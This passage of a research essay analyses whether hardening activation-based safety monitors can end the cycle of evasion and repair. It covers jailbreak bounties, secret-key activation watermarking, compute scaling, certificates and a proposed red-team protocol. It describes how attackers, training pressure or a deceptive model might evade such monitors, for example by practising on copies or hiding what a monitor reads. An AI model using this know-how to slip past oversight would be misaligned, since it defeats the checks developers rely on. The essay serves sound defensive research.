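| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |

The new system clearly uses much less computing power, but its gain in robustness is less certain because the estimate is based on a single discovered vulnerability. If the new system were no more robust than the oldest one, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time.

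The measured cost of evasion depends on who is trying. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $174,000 of labor, which would discourage an amateur but not a government. The person who found the vulnerability needed only 30 hours. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak, but nobody there had found one for the two-stage system without a probe either, and expert testers outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

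### Keeping part of the monitor secret

Activation watermarking is the secret-key method that Aremu and colleagues designed so that attackers can't practice on an exact copy of the monitor.

The developer uses the key to choose a random direction w for each layer that the monitor reads. The developer then fine-tunes the model so that its activations h point toward w during harmful answers and away from it during harmless ones. A penalty keeps the model's word probabilities close to what they were before. For each token of an answer, the monitor computes the cosine similarity

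c = (h · w) / (|h| · |w|)

which is 1 if h points along w, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The monitor adds these values across layers, averages them over the answer with more weight on later tokens, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

The key hides only the direction. An attacker who knew the model and the method could closely copy an ordinary probe, because training a probe for harmfulness on the same model is likely to produce a similar direction. A random direction is chosen independently of the model's existing concepts. Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Knowing one key therefore reveals almost nothing about another.

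The March version of *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a security game. The provider commits to a key and a threshold. The attacker prepares prompts, practicing on monitors with other keys, and sends them to the provider's model. The first time the model gives a harmful answer, the attacker wins if the monitor raises no alarm and loses if it does.

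The March abstract reports that the watermark outperformed guard models (language models that classify text) by up to 52%. In the later version, attackers who had practiced on a different key evaded the watermark 37% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. They evaded two guard models 79% and 85% of the time, and an ordinary probe 93%. Practicing on four other keys at once gave about the same result as practicing on one, although this test included only 16 attacks.

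The watermark looks less effective when the attacker ignores the monitor and only tries to get a harmful answer, because the same attack then evaded it 68% of the time. Practicing on the wrong key seems to have made the attack worse, so a sensible attacker wouldn't practice. If attackers use whichever version works better, they evade the watermark 68% of the time and the other monitors 88 to 93% of the time, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one. If attackers lost an account with each alarm, they would lose an average of 1.7 accounts before getting through at 37% evasion, but only 0.5 at 68%.

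A leaked key removes the protection, because an attacker can then practice on an exact copy of the monitor. The developer can then choose a new key and fine-tune the model again, whereas an ordinary probe has no key to change. The fine-tuning slightly reduces the model's ability, by up to about two percentage points on the benchmarks tested.

Feedback is a harder problem because the results cover only attackers who never learn the monitor's verdict. If the provider blocks an answer or closes an account, the attacker can infer that the monitor raised an alarm. A secret monitor is therefore easier to protect if the provider uses it to investigate later instead of blocking answers immediately.

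The key also gives no protection if the developer includes the watermark score in the training objective. Training can lower the score without anyone revealing the key, because the developer's program uses the key to calculate each weight update. Outside training, the model doesn't receive its score, but the fine-tuning has already built the secret direction into its weights. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model could use that information to avoid detection.

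### How attack and defense computing scale

Evasion could become harder or easier as attackers and defenders both use more resources. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using language models fine-tuned for classification tasks such as spotting spam. Their main experiments used Pythia, a family of open research models, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

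Adversarial training hardened the models. Each round added 200 new attacks to a growing pool and trained the models on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for every model size.

The researchers then measured how much computing an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. On the spam task, the results roughly follow

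attack computing ∝ (defense computing)^k

If k is 1, the attacker has to double spending whenever the defender does. k was below 1 for every model size studied, which favors the attacker. If k were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

Larger models shifted the balance toward the defender. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This comparison sets the compute for all of the defender's training against the compute for attacking a single example. The defender trains once to protect against many attackers, who must each use their own compute unless they find a method they can share.

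Large models were more robust than small models to attacks that differed slightly from those in training, but no model was reliably robust to attacks that differed more.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalyzed the Pythia data and found that the computing needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much computing for defense. It would also need about ten times as much computing to train, because all the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text. Defense would therefore take up a smaller share of the total computing as models grow. The 95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78, supports the same conclusion because it lies entirely below 1.

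Canale warns against extending such results to much larger models, because part of the cost can grow faster with size but be too small to notice in small models. Suppose the true cost is N^0.6 + 0.001 · N^1.2, where N is the model's size as a multiple of the smallest model's. The second term makes up 6% of the cost at N = 1,000, half at N = 100,000, and most of it at larger sizes. The largest Pythia model is about 1,500 times the size of the smallest.

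The effort a repair takes also depends on whether the defender knows what to repair. In another of Canale's experiments, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove a planted backdoor when the trigger was known. Without that knowledge, the backdoor survived safety training in four of five model sizes. The effort measured for fixing a known vulnerability is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to fix all of them.

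Neither study measured activation monitors. Refitting a probe takes far less compute than retraining a language model, which could improve the defender's position, but nobody seems to have measured k for repeatedly refitted probes.

### Small harms, catastrophes and free searches

The cost argument works best for harms such as spam and petty fraud, where each success brings in so little money that a modest rise in cost can make attacks unprofitable. Even if attacks stay profitable, a monitor that stops 90% of attempts prevents roughly 90% of the harm, as long as attackers don't try more often.

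Raising the cost of evasion works much less well when one success could be catastrophic. In the earlier example, reducing r to 0.4 left the attacker with no profit. If the harmful work were worth $10 million instead of $10,000, the same attacker would expect to gain about $2 million at a cost of $2,000. The developer would have to raise the attacker's costs a thousandfold to remove that profit through costs alone. An attacker who wants to kill people may not care about profit, in which case only their budget and ability limit them.

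A safeguard that stops almost every attacker can still fail when there are many of them. If 1,000 groups each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Letting one group through would be an excellent result for a spam filter but a disaster if that group were building a biological weapon. Governments may also not accept safeguards that are difficult but possible to evade. Aremu and colleagues mention that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on a government's orders three days after its release, following a report of a possible way around its safeguards.

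An attacker may also be able to avoid the monitor by using another model. If an unmonitored model can do the same harmful work, making evasion harder protects the company's own service but doesn't prevent much harm. The monitor matters most when the model it protects can do something dangerous that freely available models can't.

When the pressure to evade comes from training, most of these deterrents disappear. The developer has already paid for the computing, the training process gets the monitor's score at every step, and there is no account to close. Only the loss of ability still deters evasion, because it lowers the task reward. If an alarm reduces a model's reward by 0.4, training would favor an evasion that reduced the task reward by 0.1, but not one that reduced it by 0.5.

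The ability a model loses by evading a monitor may also shrink during training. A user attacking a finished model has to accept that loss, but training can keep adjusting the weights until the model both evades the monitor and does the task well. The loss measured in attacks on a finished model could therefore be a poor guide to what would discourage evasion during training.

By contrast, a model that tries to evade a monitor on its own initiative can't practice against the monitor's score, and a single confirmed alarm could lead the developer to shut it down. If a monitor catches half of all harmful acts and each detection is independent, a model has about a one in 1,000 chance of committing ten of them unnoticed. But if the same blind spot hides all ten, the chance is much higher, up to one half.

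## What result would show that the cycle has ended

The cycle has ended only if extra effort stops helping attackers. If hardening makes a monitor take ten times as much effort to evade, attackers who put in ten times the effort can still evade it as often as before. A result showing that the cycle has ended therefore has to cover attackers who try harder than anyone has so far.

### Ended for which attackers

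Whether the cycle has ended depends on the threat model, because anyone who can switch off a monitor can evade it. For a given threat model, the cycle has ended if no adversary it covers can evade the monitor more often than the developer can tolerate, and further rounds of attack and repair wouldn't change this.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) says that a threat model has to state the attacker's goal and knowledge, which inputs the attacker may use, who moves first and whether the game repeats. It found that papers on image defenses rarely connected these rules to a real threat. A common example was an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, although the attacker could knock the sign over instead. Activation monitors fit best into the paper's category for spam and malware, where an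 attacker may write anything that still delivers its payload.

The order of moves matters because any fixed attack method produces inputs with a typical pattern, and a defender who moves second can train a monitor on that pattern. Catching all of last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence that the cycle has ended.

The harm has to be specific too, since what counts as harm depends on the setting and the adversary, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A usable threat model might describe a user who has full copies of the model and the monitor and can pay for 1,000 hours of skilled work, but can't change the deployed model. The user wants an AI agent to send a confidential file to an outsider, and the developer can tolerate undetected success in 1% of attempts.

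### Why a lack of published attacks proves little

When nobody publishes a new attack for a while, attackers may have failed, or few may have tried. In February 2025, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al.) predicted that fewer would try. Outside researchers had broken more than 50 published defenses by designing attacks specifically for them. The paper expected many researchers to lack the resources or incentive to repeat this work on language models, because the models cost much more to run and automated attacks on them are inefficient.

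Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that a new monitor has a serious weakness. If someone would have an 80% chance of finding and publishing such a weakness within a year, a year with no published weakness should lower your estimate to 64%. If that chance was only 10%, the same year should lower your estimate to just 89%.

The prediction was partly wrong, because researchers had bypassed twelve recent language-model defenses by October 2025. But outsiders can't examine a private monitor on a private model.

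Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general, but they distinguish typical attacks from the worst ones and see hardly any progress against the worst.

### A mathematical certificate

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter a classifier's decision. It would end the cycle for that set of changes, whatever attacks people invented later.

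For large networks, the main way to get one is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how strong its guarantee is. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. That answer can't change if an attacker alters the input by less than

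R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

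The guarantee works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and a small change to the input moves the cloud only slightly. In the worst case, all the copies that get a different answer lie on the side toward which the attacker moves. With two possible answers, the share of copies that keep the original answer then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ)

where |δ| is the size of the change. In the example, a change of size 1 lowers the share from 99% to 63%. At 1.16 it reaches 50%, and beyond that the other answer can win. The proof assumes nothing about the network.

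Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their network gave a correct and certified answer on 49% of images for changes of size 0.5, and on 12% for changes of size 3. These changes are small, since a change of size 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by only 8 steps out of 255 each. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies of the image and 110 seconds of computing, and had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because the method estimates the probabilities from a sample.

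The larger problem for monitors is the shape of the protected set. Without further knowledge of the network, the method protects exactly a ball around the input, which contains all changes up to a certain size. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have extended it to other shapes, such as stretched balls. But the distance between two prompts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ, so a ball big enough to contain every way of asking for a cyberattack would also contain harmless requests. A monitor that gave the same answer throughout the ball would misclassify some requests.

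A certificate can also look more impressive than it is. Every linear probe already has one, because no change to the activations can flip its decision if the change is smaller than

|score| / |w|

where |w| is the length of the list of weights. The example probe with weights (1, 0.5, 2) and a score of 1.0 can withstand any change smaller than 1/√5.25, or about 0.44. This is a valid proof, but a user changes words, and different words can move the activations much further than that. A certificate also shows only that a decision is stable. If a monitor misses a harmful request, the proof guarantees that it will miss slightly altered versions too, and a monitor that flags everything is trivially certifiable.

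No activation monitor seems to have a certificate that covers a realistic range of harmful requests. The proofs about defendability come closest, but they cover things like decision trees, not language models.

### A cost gap that the developer can widen

Cryptographers choose a key long enough that no one has the computing power to carry out the best known attack. They rely on the computation needed for that attack growing much faster than the computation needed for the defense as the key gets longer, and rarely prove that breaking the code is impossible.

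Suppose an attack on a monitor takes one unit of effort, and each repair adds one more. After 20 repairs, the attack takes 21 units. If the developer could instead add 20 bits to a secret key, and each bit doubled the work of finding it, the attack would take 2^20 units, or about a million. To stop an attacker limited to 1,000 units of effort, the developer would need about 1,000 repairs but only 10 key bits.

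A gap like this would end the cycle for every attacker below a stated budget, but a developer can't detect it from the first few steps. After one step, both defenses have doubled the effort an attack takes. After two steps, the attack takes 3 units of effort against one defense and 4 against the other, and after five steps it takes 6 and 32. The developer therefore has to measure the effort needed to evade the monitor at many settings before claiming that it grows exponentially.

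The easiest attack may not involve the key. Attackers often evaded activation watermarking without knowing its key, so a longer key probably wouldn't have stopped them. No activation monitor has been shown to make attack exponentially harder than defense, and when researchers hardened language models by adversarial training, the resources needed for attack grew more slowly than those needed for defense.

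### Evasion that removes the harm

If a model can't do harm without the activations that a monitor reads, an attacker can't disguise those activations without ruining the harmful work. Any evasion would then be useless to the attacker.

A plot with one point per attack could show that the cycle has ended. The horizontal axis gives the share of harmful attempts that the monitor catches at a fixed false-positive rate, and the vertical axis gives the harm achieved, as a share of what the attacker could achieve without a monitor. Ordinary attacks that the monitor catches appear at the upper right, and attacks that leave the model confused appear at the bottom. Attacks that evade the monitor and still cause high harm appear at the upper left. If attacks cannot avoid detection without losing most of their harm, that corner stays empty however many attacks people add.

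A single number makes attacks easier to compare:

undetected harm ≈ harm achieved × (1 − share caught)

An attack that achieves 90% of the harm but is caught 95% of the time scores 0.045, about the same as the 0.05 for an attack that is never caught but achieves only 5% of the harm. An attack that achieves 60% of the harm and is caught 30% of the time scores 0.42, which would refute the claim of inseparability.

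The corner of the plot with low detection and high harm could also be empty because the attackers were unskilled. Crude disguises tend to confuse the model, so testing only those would make it look as if evading almost any monitor also removes the harm. The attackers have to search for disguises that combine low detection with high harm.

A poor measure of harm can have the same effect. If a language model judges the harm and misses some of the same harmful cases as the monitor, those cases would appear at the bottom of the plot instead of in the upper left corner, where they belong.

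The developer can run one check without an attacker, by removing whatever the monitor reads from the activations and testing whether the model can still do the harm. If it can, the monitor fails the check, because the model doesn't need what the monitor reads. An ordinary probe might well fail, since only a small part of the probes Anthropic examined in Claude lay in the workspace the model used for reasoning. Passing wouldn't be conclusive, because a model under pressure might learn to store the same information in another form.

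No activation monitor has met this standard. Evading monitors made a model worse at a complex coding task, but an attack that reduces a model's ability somewhat can still do a good deal of harm.

### Success rates that level off

Repeated attacks could show that a monitor works even if nobody understands why. In each round, new attackers with full knowledge of the monitor would try to evade it, and the developer would then fix the weaknesses they found. The cycle would appear to be over if the attackers' success rate fell to a low level and stayed there as the rounds continued and the attackers' budgets grew.

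The budgets have to grow because, at a fixed budget, a monitor that attackers can't evade may look the same as one they could evade with more effort. The figures in this table are invented.

| Hours of work per attacker | Success before hardening | Success if the cycle has ended | Success if evasion only costs more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 85% | 2% | 3% |
| 100 | 95% | 2% | 30% |
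| 1,000 | 98% | 2% | 85% |

A test limited to 10 hours couldn't distinguish between the monitors in the last two columns, and a test limited to one hour would make the wrong one look slightly better.

The attackers have to be new because people who worked through earlier rounds may keep adapting old ideas. In Go, the hardened program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against but lost to a new one.

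A success rate can also level off because the attackers' search has stalled. One warning sign is what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, where a defense appears to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. This should be impossible, because the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one. In the tests of activation watermarking, attackers who practiced on monitors with other keys similarly did worse than attackers who ignored the monitor. Their 37% success rate therefore can't be a floor, because they could have done better by ignoring the monitor too.

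What evidence there is on activation monitors points away from convergence, since attackers reportedly still found evasions after more than 70 rounds of retraining.

### Surviving long, paid tests

Developers can also pay independent people to attack a monitor and report how long it survives. If a monitor has a true failure rate of p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% with n = 3,000 gives

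p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the monitor's failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for cases drawn the same way as the test cases. Suppose one harmful prompt in 10,000 gets past the monitor. A random sample of 3,000 harmful prompts would contain no such prompt about 74% of the time. An attacker who finds one can reuse it, so the monitor's failure rate against that attacker could be close to 100%.

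Attempts by human testers also aren't independent, since one person may send hundreds of versions of the same idea. Hours of work are probably a better unit. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found four jailbreaks on Anthropic's oldest system, after an average of 27 self-reported hours each. With each of these, the model answered every question in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours on the newest system, the one with a probe. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, this result implies with 95% confidence that each one takes an average of at least 580 hours.

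This is the best record any activation monitor has on this standard, and it is evidence about people like those testers. But the 580-hour figure may not hold for outside experts like those who broke the company's previous system after it had survived a bounty program.

### A result that would settle the question the other way

Evading one monitor doesn't show that every monitor will fail. To prove that hardening can't end the cycle, someone would have to show that, for every monitor a developer could practically run, an attacker can find an evasion that takes little effort and leaves the harmful behavior working. The proof would also have to apply to models that come from ordinary training. Existing theorems don't prove this, because in them an adversary deliberately builds the circuits that defeat every efficient defender.

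A demonstration could be persuasive without a proof. One example would be an automatic method that evades each new monitor with roughly the same effort, including monitors designed after the method became public. If larger and better monitors didn't take more effort to evade, most optimists would probably give up on hardening against users who have a copy of the monitor. A long list of broken monitors would be weaker evidence, because the monitors might share a flaw that later designers can fix.

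Even such a demonstration would apply only to its own threat model, and not to pressure from training or from the model itself.

### Monitors that remain accurate under training

Paid testers and certificates mostly address users who attack a finished model. A ranking of transparency tools from 2022 is more concerned with pressure from training and from the model itself. (Transparency tools are methods for finding out what a model is doing internally, including monitors.)

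The lowest of its eight levels only requires researchers to understand individual parts of a finished model. Higher levels require answers about the whole model, such as whether any part of it is planning to deceive anyone. Some also require the tool to be robust to training, meaning it still gives correct answers after a developer trains the model directly on the tool's output. The hardest levels require the tool to work on a model that deliberately behaves well in training so it can pursue other goals later.

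An ordinary probe ranks low because it tests for one thing at one place in the model and isn't robust to training if it stays frozen. Refitted probes succeeded in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, but this is evidence that the refitting procedure can withstand training, not that any particular probe can.

If a monitor and a harm were truly inseparable, training could lower the monitor's score only by removing the harm, so the monitor would be robust to training with respect to that harm. Convergence would be evidence of this robustness if the test included training as an adversary. Surviving attacks by paid users is hardly any evidence of it, because those users can't change the weights. A certificate that covered every possible input would be a claim about the whole model, but it would also have to cover changes to the weights to be evidence of robustness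 to training.

In the ranking, a deceptive model is a harder adversary than training because it could plan around a monitor, while training proceeds in small steps that developers might learn to follow. This order is debatable, since training uses the monitor's score, which a model usually can't see. But the ranking does identify a real difficulty, because a developer whose monitor works only on non-deceptive models needs another way to know whether a model is deceptive.

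### A test that combines inseparability and convergence

Inseparability and convergence are probably the two most informative standards for current monitors. A developer can test both without a proof, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. Larger budgets make it less likely that the upper left corner of the plot is empty only because the attacks were clumsy, and measuring harm keeps a useless evasion from counting as a success.

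In the test, the harm is an AI agent in a simulated company sending a planted confidential file to an outside address. A program checks whether the file arrived, so nobody has to judge how harmful a text is. The developer keeps the model, the monitor and the monitor's threshold fixed. The threshold flags at most 0.1% of ordinary work, including legitimate file transfers.

Before anyone attacks it, the monitor should beat a text classifier trained on the same examples, at the same false-positive rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested a published monitor called Latent Guard on activations from the end of the user's instruction. It did worse than a classifier based on word counts, and other probes only matched a classifier that used numerical summaries of the sentences. If a monitor detects nothing beyond what the text reveals, disguising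 the text may be enough to evade it.

Each round uses new teams of adversaries that have the model's weights, the monitor and its training data, and can see the monitor's score for every attempt. If the monitor has a secret key, only the key is hidden from them. In a separate part of the test, the adversary is a training process that rewards the agent for sending the file and penalizes a high monitor score, while the developer refits the monitor on a fixed schedule. Earlier studies of refitted probes left out this case, in which harmful behavior earns more reward than honest behavior.

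The developer also has to know whether the teams are capable of finding weaknesses. Schwinn and colleagues point out that the usual check for attacks on image classifiers, removing all limits on the attack, doesn't work for language models, because even unlimited attacks often fail without a lot of manual work. They suggest practice targets with a known solution, such as a model that reveals a secret only in response to a hidden input. The developer could similarly give each team a copy of the monitor with a planted weakness. If a team can't find that weakness, its failure against the real monitor is little evidence that the monitor is robust.

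In each round, three attack teams get 10 hours of work each, three get 100 and three get 1,000, with computing power in proportion. That comes to 3,330 hours, or $333,000 at $100 an hour. After each round, the developer sees the successful attacks, hardens the monitor and recruits new teams.

The developer runs each team's best attack on 3,000 new tasks and counts how often the file arrives without an alarm. The calculation for 3,000 independent trials is valid here because the attack is fixed and the tasks are a random sample. The developer also records how often the attack works with the monitor switched off, which gives the points for the plot. After every repair, the developer measures the false-positive rate again, because a monitor can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything.

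**The stopping rule.** The developer commits to this rule before the first round. For the user in the threat model, the cycle counts as over if three rounds in a row meet all of these conditions:

- No team gets the file out undetected in more than 1% of tasks.
- The teams with 1,000 hours do no better than those with 100.
- The teams find the planted weakness.
- The false-positive rate stays within its limit.

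If the 10-hour teams fail but the 1,000-hour teams keep succeeding, hardening has only increased the time evasion takes. If ten rounds pass without three clean rounds in a row, the developer reports that the monitor did not meet the standard. The training part is judged separately, by whether the refitted monitor still catches the agent sending the file.

A pass would apply only to one harm, one model and budgets of up to 1,000 hours. It would rest on just nine failures by teams with the largest budget. Even if those teams were a fair sample, the next team's chance of success could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 failures in a row and about $5.9 million in labor.
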